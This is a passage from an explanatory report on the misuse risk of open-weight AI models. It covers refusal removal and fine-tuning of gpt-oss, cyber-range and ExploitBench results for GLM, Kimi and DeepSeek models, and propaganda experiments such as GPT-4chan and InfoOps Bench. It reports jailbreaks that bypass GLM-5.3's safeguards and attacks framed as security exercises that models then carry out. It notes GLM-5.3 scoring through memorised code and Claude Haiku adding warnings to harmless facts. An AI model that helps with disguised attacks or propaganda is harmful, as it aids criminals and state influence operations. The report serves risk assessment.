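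The researchers also looked at whether reducing the biology data in a model's pretraining had made it safer. OpenAI had filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction seemed to have no substantial effect.

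Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might therefore gain little from quickly training gpt-oss on more biology. But they also list restoring the filtered documents as a possible way to get better performance from the model. Halving a dataset is also a weak test of data filtering, because a model may not need to see every mention of a fact to learn it. The result doesn't show what happens when a developer removes a subject almost completely.

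### What repeated attempts add

An attacker whose first attempt fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of tries has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries, and a 75% chance in 69. So a model that nearly always fails can still be useful to someone who can run it many times and tell when it succeeds.

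However, a language model's attempts at a task are not independent. If it misunderstands the task once, it will probably misunderstand it again, and it may be unable to solve some tasks at all. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of success per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate per attempt is still 2%, but after 50 attempts at each task it will have solved only about 44% of them, and it can never solve more than half.

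Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by adding an exponent to the formula:

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

With α = 1, this is the same as the first formula. With a smaller α, each additional try counts for less. For example, with α = 0.5, 100 tries count as only 10 independent tries. The researchers fitted this curve to gpt-oss's scores and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per task to solve 75% of the professional CTFs.

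The figure is rough because the formula assumes that success approaches 100% with enough tries. It allows for similar failures but not for tasks the model can never solve. If more than a quarter of the tasks are of that kind, the model will not reach 75% however many times it tries.

How much 367 tries would hinder an attacker depends on where they take place. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer loses only the cost of computing when a try fails. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could feasibly make many tries this way. On a live system, each failure may alert the defenders, who can block the attacker or fix the weakness.

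A small change to the calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p = 2%, and each failure leads to a permanent block with probability d = 10%. Even if the attacker never stops voluntarily, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)] = 0.02 / 0.118 ≈ 17%

Without blocking, the chance would approach 100%. Detection protects less when the attacker can get the software the target runs, because they can make their failed attempts in private and use a working exploit on the live system once.

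### What OpenAI's test could have missed

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's limit. Their training set was small and uneven, with many cryptography tasks but no real flaws still unknown to the software's maker. They used fairly simple scaffolding, and other researchers had got better results from systems that keep track of progress and divide a task among several agents. Some margins of error were several points wide, especially in hacking, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

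They also warn against looking only at marginal risk, because a series of releases could bring open models to High even if each one adds little to those before it.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outside experts to check the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to the model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked highly urgent.

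In October 2025 METR published an account of its part in the review. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones. OpenAI only partly met the sixth urgent request, which was for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can see that the trained gpt-oss scored below o3 but can't check how far either model was from High.

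OpenAI considered only those recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not judge whether the company should publish the weights. The material METR first received included results and transcripts from OpenAI's earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed METR's account of the review before publication. METR removed a reference to differences between drafts of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

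METR also notes that the review did not cover groups with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights. A security company could do the same.

### Large gains for under $36

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, reached a more worrying result on a far smaller budget. They allowed their attacker eight hours on a high-end graphics chip, which cost less than $36, and no help from experts or stronger models. Their agent used a 32-billion-parameter coding model from the Qwen family. It solved 58% of 36 CTFs from a high-school competition in one try, and the researchers raised this to above 81% within the budget.

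Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually well suited to this kind of improvement because an attacker can easily tell, without an expert, whether an attempt worked.

The researchers compared five ways to use the computing budget. An attacker could repeat the task, allow more steps per attempt, have the model revise its own instructions after a failure, fine-tune it on its own successes, or have it redesign the agent's workflow. Revising the instructions worked best, leaving an average of 6.7 of the 36 tasks unsolved after ten rounds. Repeating the task ten times left 7.3, so most of the improvement came from having more attempts.

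Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts also made it better than the original at tasks it had not seen. But collecting the attempts, training on them and testing the result used 7.1 of the eight available chip-hours, which left little compute for repeated tries. Longer training also made the agent's attempts more alike, so repeating a task helped less.

An attacker therefore gains less from the same computing budget against a live system. An attacker with only one chance can't try repeatedly and has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing attacks that allow repeated tries separately from those that allow only one.

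### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, partly because they count success differently. Wei and colleagues compared success in one try with success in many. OpenAI gave gpt-oss 12 tries even when measuring its starting score, so that score already included much of the benefit that Wei and colleagues measured as a gain.

Task difficulty also matters. Wei and colleagues ran the same agent on two harder sets of CTFs. The table shows the average number of tasks it solved in a single try with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 steps.

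| Source of the tasks | Number of tasks | 10 steps | 20 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school competition | 36 | 17.3 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
| University-run competition | 200 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 6.8 |
| Cybench | 40 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

With 20 steps, the agent solved more than half of the high-school tasks but only about 3% of the university-run tasks and 6.5% of Cybench. With more steps, it solved 3.6 more of the 36 high-school tasks and fewer than two more of the 200 university-run tasks.

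The formula for repeated attempts explains much of this. If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, ten independent tries raise its chance to 97%. If it solves a task once in a thousand tries, ten tries raise its chance to only 1%. Methods that use little compute are most useful when the model already succeeds some of the time. Wei and colleagues did find that repetition helped on all three sets, including on hard tasks, with diminishing returns.

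The models also started from different levels. The Qwen agent often repeated a command that had failed or wrote output that the software could not read. Revising its instructions reduced the average number of tasks with formatting errors from 2.9 to 0.2. Because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively, it may have had fewer errors that were this easy to fix.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but no one has tested it by training one model the same way on easy and hard tasks. For now, it seems reasonable to expect cheap training to improve a model's performance against simple targets, and to help much less against targets the model almost never defeats.

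### The case for training attackers

Some researchers think that defenders should train models to attack. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that sophisticated attacks have required scarce experts, so criminals have used them on valuable targets and sent generic attacks to everyone else. AI agents could make tailored attacks cheap enough to use against small or neglected systems too.

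An attacker with thousands of targets can profit even if most attempts fail. At a 2% success rate, attacking 1,000 targets yields 20 successes on average. An attacker blocked by one target can still try another, so detecting failed attempts protects live systems less against this kind of crime. Detection would protect them more if many targets shared information about attacks.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that refusals, data filters and access controls will not stop attackers who can modify an open model or build their own. Defenders would then need to predict how attacks will unfold, as security companies already do when they hire people to break into their clients' systems. Most hacking agents still follow expert-designed workflows. Zhuo and colleagues want researchers to train agents in cyber ranges, where the agents can learn from whether their exploits work, and to build tests that cover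 every stage of an attack.

They propose strict controls on the resulting models. Developers would test how capable each version is and use the results to decide where it may run. The attacking agents would stay in isolated, audited cyber ranges. Only outputs that defenders can use would leave the ranges, such as patches, tests or separate agents trained to find and repair flaws.

The paper also considers several objections. Training may be difficult because good records of real attacks are scarce and models are poor at using specialist security tools. Criminals may avoid unreliable agents, or AI progress may slow. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals have profited from unreliable tools before, that automating part of an attack could be enough, and that planning on slower progress would be risky. They concede that keeping expert-level attack skills in responsible hands would be a significant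 challenge.

Their case for studying AI attacks is stronger than their case for training special models to carry them out. If general agent skill is the main limit, as Wallace and colleagues believe, defenders may get most of the benefit from testing an ordinary capable model in a cyber range. Special training would add less, and a leaked attack model, like any open model, could not be recalled. The case for special training would be stronger if experiments showed that specially trained models find important flaws that general models miss.

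### Stronger models since gpt-oss

OpenAI's finding that no model could complete a cyber range applies to models from mid-2025. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. Open models have also improved. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), AISI found that an unmodified Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the closed Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

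It is hard to predict from gpt-oss how much malicious fine-tuning would add to a model like Kimi. Kimi's general training may already have brought out most of its hacking ability, in which case extra training would add little. But a stronger model also has more tasks that it solves only some of the time, and Wei and colleagues found cheap gains on such tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, cut hacking data before releasing the weights. An attacker could try to restore what Moonshot left out, and a worst-case study could measure how much that would cost.

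No study of training a stronger open model to be better at hacking appears to be public as of early December 2026. Public evidence on hacking by the strongest open models therefore comes mainly from tests of the versions their developers released. Casper and colleagues note more generally that little safety research deals specifically with open-weight models.

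## Tests of hacking ability in open models as released

Testing an unmodified model shows how well it can hack before any fine-tuning. It also shows whether the model refuses hacking requests, and so whether anyone would need to train those refusals away. In 2026 two government bodies, AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States, tested several leading open models soon after their release. Anthropic, the security firm Irregular and the research group Epoch AI ran their own tests.

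### Single tasks and a simulated company

In July 2026, AISI published results for two open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. It first gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. AISI rates 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 8 as suitable for someone with ten or more years in the field, and the rest as somewhere in between. Each model had five attempts at each task.

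GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, a closed Anthropic model released five months before it.

AISI then ran both models on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. From the two sets of results, AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

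GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the range and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the general ability to keep a long task on course. Fine-tuning on security tasks would help mainly with a lack of hacking skill. Wallace and colleagues had attributed most of gpt-oss's failures to difficulty keeping long tasks on course.

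The open models were also cheaper, so an attacker could make more attempts for the same money. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro.

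In a preliminary joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released later in July, reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. A year earlier, gpt-oss had completed none of OpenAI's cyber ranges.

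### Working exploits

Several testers used ExploitBench, so their results can be compared. It consists of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test runs the submitted code and scores what it achieves, from triggering the flaw up to arbitrary code execution (making the program run any code the attacker chooses).

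In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on 7 flaws, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). It reached the test's top tier on an eighth by taking control of which instruction the program would run next. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that tier once, and GLM-5.2 never did. GLM-5.3 cost about $17 per flaw.

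The table compares ExploitBench scores as shares of the maximum. The CAISI figures for every model except GLM-5.3 come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Japan's institute | CAISI | AISI and CAISI jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | – | – | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33% | 38% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | about 61%, best of three tries | – |
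| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 57% | – |

The scores for GLM-5.2 agree well, which is some reason to trust the test. The two scores for GLM-5.3 differ partly because Japan's institute gave the model one try per flaw, while CAISI gave it three and counted the best. Counting the best of three can raise a score a lot. A model that gets 12 points on half its tries and 4 on the other half would average 8 with one try per flaw and 11 with the best of three.

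Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April because it considered the model's hacking skills dangerous. Within about five months, an open model had come close to matching it.

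Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a business interest in finding that open rivals are dangerous, but others have also found GLM-5.3 skilled at hacking. CAISI tested the model independently and published an assessment twelve days before Anthropic's, calling GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. Japan's institute later got similar results.

### A test that almost missed it

Japan's institute nearly published the opposite conclusion after its first round of tests, in which GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The institute checked the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted no code for scoring on 32 of the 41 flaws.

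The software connecting the model to the test was at least partly at fault. The institute changed how that software handled the model's earlier reasoning and switched on the model's reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then submitted code for every flaw and scored 8.34, while GLM-5.2's score rose only to 3.37. Because the institute made three changes at once, it could not tell which one mattered.

A low score on any test of a model as released may reflect a poor set-up, and an attacker who runs the model privately has plenty of time to find a better one. The institute itself warns that a model may have an ability that a particular test did not reveal.

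Scores can also be too high. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had put into open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot what has changed. ExploitBench has a related weakness because it uses publicly known flaws, and the model may have seen explanations or exploits for them.

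Memorisation makes these scores weak evidence that a model can find new flaws. It matters less for attacks on unpatched systems, where a memorised exploit works as well as a new one.

### What further training did for GLM

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 also offer evidence of how much further training can improve a model. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built both on the same 700-billion-parameter base model and attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further training, mainly reinforcement learning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments to get better at finding flaws.

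If Z.ai's account is right, later training alone raised the ExploitBench score from 21% to 52% and the number of flaws exploited at the top tier from zero to eight. OpenAI's extra training of gpt-oss, by contrast, had hardly improved its hacking scores. Z.ai started from a much stronger model and probably had more suitable training tasks.

This result suggests that a finished open model can still have considerable room to improve at hacking. But Z.ai was also improving the model's general coding at the time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the security tasks. The result also doesn't show what an outsider could do with a smaller budget.

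### An open model level with a restricted one

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model, had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new cyber ranges. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November.

The new ranges have better defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes the first, Doing Life, as a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the weaker login methods are switched off.

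Martin reported that Kimi completed the attack on Doing Life in three of ten runs and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but didn't finish. Neither model completed the hardest range, Zero Energy, although two newer closed models from OpenAI had already done so.

Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and two successes with a rate of about 3% to 56%. "Comparable" is therefore a fair description, but either model could be much better than the other.

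AISI put the cost of a successful run with Kimi at about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker who succeeded three times in ten would pay about $140 per success, which is still very little compared with a skilled attacker's wages.

Faisal also notes that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test but ran Kimi as Moonshot released it. This is a sensible way to compare ability, and CAISI does much the same with other closed models. But most attackers can't get Mythos 5 without its safeguards, and many can't get it at all, so Kimi is more useful to them even if the two models are equally skilled.

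In Irregular's tests on simulated networks, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, moving between machines and repairing its own scripts when they failed. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, though AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

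### How far behind open models are

AISI says its estimate of 4 to 7 months has broadly held since July. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Lyptus Research compared models by how long their tasks would take a person and found a lag of about 5.7 months, as The Decoder reported.

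These figures are close, given how much the researchers' methods differed. Some of the variation comes from the choice of tasks. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's narrow tasks but fell behind a weaker model on the range, so a test with more long attacks would have put it further behind. Epoch's index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of only about four months in the first part of 2026.

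The estimated lag between open and closed models also depends on the date from which researchers count. Suppose that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview, which was four months old when GLM-5.3 came out in August. Counting from GLM-5.3's release gives a lag of four months. If GLM-5.3 was still the best open model in October, counting from October gives six months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's estimate in the second way, as a comparison between today's best open model and closed models from 6 to 7 months ago. This may explain part of the difference between Epoch's estimate and AISI's lower figures.

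Luck can also make the lag look longer than it is. The first model to pass a given score was often lucky, and researchers usually test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to pass early by chance (*How far behind are open models?*).

The amount of computing that testers allow also has a large effect on the results. In the Lyptus study, the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when allowed two million tokens and 10.5 hours when allowed ten million. A tester who gives open models a smaller allowance or a worse set-up will make them look less capable than they are. AISI thinks its July tests slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

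Open models can also become more dangerous while their lag behind closed models, measured in months, stays the same. In spring 2026 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen on its ranges. In July AISI did not know whether open models would repeat those jumps. By December Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a closed model released after them. The lag was about the same as before, but attackers could now download a much more capable model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

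### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no security software to stop the attack, so a model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The attacker also starts inside the network, and the range's designers deliberately included a route to the goal, which a real network may not have.

Alarms could stop many long attacks. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 3% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out. The chance of completing them all unnoticed is 0.97³², or about 38%, so defenders would stop more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded on the range. The real chance of detection would vary from step to step, and a model might learn to work more quietly if noisy actions could get it shut out. No current results from these ranges show how well open models would avoid detection.

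AISI's newer ranges add some of the missing defences but still have no people responding to the attack. The institute says success on them does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

ExploitBench is also easier than attacking a real browser, because it runs V8 alone. A real browser adds other barriers, including a sandbox meant to contain an attack. Code that takes control of V8 in the test would not by itself take over someone's computer.

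Epoch AI partly answered this objection by testing GLM-5.3 against complete browsers in an offline environment. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that the model built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. It used security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users. Opening a web page was enough for the attack to read a file from the visitor's computer. The researchers reported a further flaw that the model had used, and Mozilla fixed it.

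Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing and took at most two days. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000, much of it on building a realistic test environment, so the first attack cost far more than the sixth. Similar attempts on Chrome cost about another $100,000 and failed. Ament and colleagues don't think these failures prove that Chrome is safe from better-prompted or stronger open models.

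The lack of human defenders matters little here, because an attacker can prepare this kind of exploit in private. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, or deliver them faster.

### When there is nothing to fine-tune away

Refusals rarely interfered with these tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a narrow task but complied after AISI asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing in AISI's tests, and AISI did not need to modify it or use a jailbreak. GLM-5.3 also refused nothing in Irregular's tests.

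CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 help to explain why. CAISI gave the model 30 requests with an openly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which often made the answers less detailed. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks of up to 300 turns each, and it never refused. The refusals seem to have depended on how a request was worded, and tasks that looked like ordinary security research did not trigger them.

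The models may have complied partly because the tests were legitimate and looked legitimate. Professional testers also build exploits, and a model that refused all such work would be of little use to defenders. But an attacker can just as easily describe an attack as an exercise. Ament and colleagues described theirs that way to GLM-5.3. The model did not refuse, and no company hosting it objected, although apart from that description the researchers' actions looked the same as a real attacker's.

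Anthropic tested how well GLM-5.3's safeguards withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them. In its simulated tests, simple techniques succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's interest as a competitor matters more here, because it chose the techniques and may have trained Claude to resist them. Claude's protections also include filters that run on Anthropic's servers. Users choosing between the two do face this difference in protection, but it doesn't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully.

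A model that complies with every request as released has a safety gap of zero, because removing its refusals adds nothing. A completely safe model would also have a gap of zero. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap on AISI's ranges is zero because everything the model can do is available from the start.

If a capable model doesn't refuse to build exploits or break into a network, an attacker therefore doesn't need harmful fine-tuning, which the experiments on refusal removal showed to be cheap. Fine-tuning could still help with openly malicious requests, or add skill, as Z.ai's own training seems to have done. But a count of modified models won't include attackers who download the original and describe the job as a security test.

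## Experiments on propaganda, persuasion and hate speech

Experiments show that open models can write propaganda, and large trials show that AI can shift the views of people who talk to it. No public experiment appears to have measured whether a fine-tuned open model changed opinion across a population.

Fine-tuning plays a smaller part here than in the experiments on refusals. In most of these studies, researchers only prompted a model, giving it instructions without changing its weights.

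### Two early demonstrations

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in progressively larger versions. It worked with the Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies on a report about how extremists might use the model. The center's researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 towards four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism. According to *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (2020), the results included convincing extremist manifestos. The paper describes the threat as text produced faster, more easily and in greater volume than by troll farms, whose workers are paid to post under false names.

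The same paper acknowledges that the fine-tuning took hours without the best hardware and that the resulting models were brittle. For example, someone with a white supremacist model could not easily make it write Islamist propaganda. A convincing manifesto also doesn't show that anyone would join a movement after reading it.

Three years later, Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher who makes YouTube videos, fine-tuned a language model on more than three million discussion threads from a 4chan board known for racist and sexist posts. He called it GPT-4chan and let it post on the same board through several automated accounts. The Next Web reported that the accounts wrote more than 10% of all posts on the board on their first day. Kilcher improved the system, ran it for another day and stopped after more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. He released a video about the project on 3 June 2022, according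 to The Gradient.

Kilcher had also put the model on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, criticised the posting experiment but at first left the model up. He explained on Hugging Face that the model's page and the video warned clearly about the model's problems, and that the site had switched off the tool for trying it in a browser. He also thought researchers could learn from testing it. According to Fortune (2022), people downloaded the model more than 1,000 times before Delangue cut off access.

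Later that month, Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulated a statement condemning the deployment, and hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed it. It cited the board's links to white supremacist violence, including a mass shooting in Buffalo the month before. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* also quotes the Google researcher Dustin Tran, who opposed the unrestricted deployment but thought a condemnation letter was the wrong way to treat a single independent researcher.

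Kilcher asked his critics to name a concrete case of harm. He had not measured the effect on readers, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that the posts were harmless. The board's users had also already chosen to read hateful posts, so studying them would reveal little about persuasion. GPT-4chan does show that one person with a fine-tuned model could produce a large share of the posts on a busy forum.

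### One unmodified model, many voices

In 2019 a propagandist needed a separate fine-tuned model for each ideology, but by 2025 a short description in a prompt was enough. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (Olejnik, 2025) used four small models without fine-tuning them and gave them eight invented personas, from far left to far right, each with its own tone and style. Three of the models were open-weight, with 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google builds into its Chrome browser.

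The models wrote 11,520 replies to 180 discussions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In half of the trials a model answered the original post, and in the other half it answered another user's counter-argument. A language model then rated from 1 to 5 how well each reply matched its persona's style, tone and politics, and the typical score was between 4.1 and 4.3.

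The choice of persona affected the results much more than the choice of model. Replies also became more extreme when the models answered a counter-argument instead of the original post. For the far-left and far-right personas, the share of strongly ideological replies rose from 42–64% to 69–85%.

None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. This isn't surprising, because most requests were for political opinions that a real person could lawfully post. The harm in an influence operation often comes from deception, such as one operator posing as hundreds of citizens, and a model can't detect that from a request for a single post. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed a similar problem with hacking requests.

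The study had no human readers, so it shows that the models can stay in character but not that they can persuade. One of the four models that wrote the replies also judged them. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, which received the lowest scores for matching a persona, but a different judge or a human panel would have been a better check.

Olejnik suggests that the personas' consistency could help defenders. Real people change their tone and contradict themselves, so an account that keeps exactly the same stance and style across many subjects might be automated. The idea is reasonable, but he did not compare the personas with human accounts. Some people are very consistent about politics, and even a fairly accurate test would flag many of them as automated.

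If 1% of accounts are automated, and a test catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of real people, then among 10,000 accounts it would flag 90 automated ones and 495 real people. Only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be automated, so platforms could use such a test to choose accounts for closer inspection, but not to decide which to ban. Olejnik also recommends looking for coordination between accounts, which a real person who posts consistently from one account would not show.

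### How often models help with state propaganda

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, give models a task closer to a real operation. Each week they pick 50 claims from news sites and social media accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They choose claims that would be harmful if widely believed and leave out any that a fact-check has found to be true. They then ask 17 unmodified models to write social media posts promoting each claim, using four versions of the request that range from a plain instruction to an invented cover story.

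A model complies if its post repeats the claim at full strength or makes it stronger. Another language model scores the responses and agreed with human raters on 92.3% of those they checked. The table shows compliance in July 2026 for most of the open models and, for comparison, two closed ones. It also shows two control tests, one with harmless political facts and one with well-supported claims critical of China.

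| Model | Weights | State-linked claims | Harmless facts | Criticism of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 62% | 96% | 41% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 66% | 91% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | open | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 76% | 99% | 92% |
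| Gemma 4 31B | open | 78% | 97% | 97% |
| Ministral 14B | open | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Most of the open models helped with most of the claims. They complied most often when asked directly, so an operator would rarely need a cover story. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, made the claims worse in more than 60% of their responses by adding details that weren't in the original. GPT-5.6 Sol never did this, and it toned down the claim in about a third of its responses.

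Removing refusals would therefore affect some models much more than others. Fine-tuning could raise compliance by at most 9 percentage points for Ministral 14B but by up to 75 for Kimi K3.

A model can score low for reasons other than recognising propaganda. Claude Haiku 4.5 often added warnings even to harmless facts, so part of its low score comes from general caution about political posts. Kimi K3 and the two DeepSeek models were much less likely to repeat criticism of China than other political facts, which looks more like censorship than a safety measure.

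Moonshot's online service blocked 55 of the 200 requests about China before Kimi K3 could answer, and Quelle and colleagues counted these blocks as refusals. Someone who runs the weights on their own machine wouldn't encounter that filter, so scores from an online service may overstate how often a downloaded copy of an open model refuses.

InfoOps Bench measures a model's willingness to comply, and its designers say it does not measure whether the posts would change anyone's beliefs. All the requests were in English, and the designers expect models to comply more often in other languages. Some of the claims are predictions or one-sided opinions that can't be judged true or false, so a high score means that a model is willing to help a state campaign, but not necessarily that it is willing to lie.

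### When fine-tuning changes a model's politics

Developers often fine-tune open models to work better in a particular language. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) tested whether a model made for Ukrainians rejects Russian propaganda and a model made for Russians repeats it. The study used Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, and three versions that other developers had fine-tuned for ordinary use. Lapa and MamayLM are meant for Ukrainian users and Saiga for Russian ones.

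The researchers chose ten disputed questions, such as whether Ukrainians are a separate nation and whether Russian forces committed atrocities in Bucha. For each, a model had to divide 100% between the position supported by the historical record and the Russian state's position. It did this in English, Ukrainian and Russian, once after a detailed analysis and once after a brief summary.

When the models wrote detailed analyses in Russian, the original Gemma gave the factual position an average of 70%. Saiga, the model for Russian users, gave it 78%, and Lapa, one of the models for Ukrainians, gave it 50.5%. The largest difference was over Russia's claim that Ukraine has a Nazi government. Saiga gave the factual position 95% and called the Russian arguments propaganda. Lapa listed much the same facts but gave the factual position 30%, because it treated the Russian arguments as a legitimate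 side of a historical debate.

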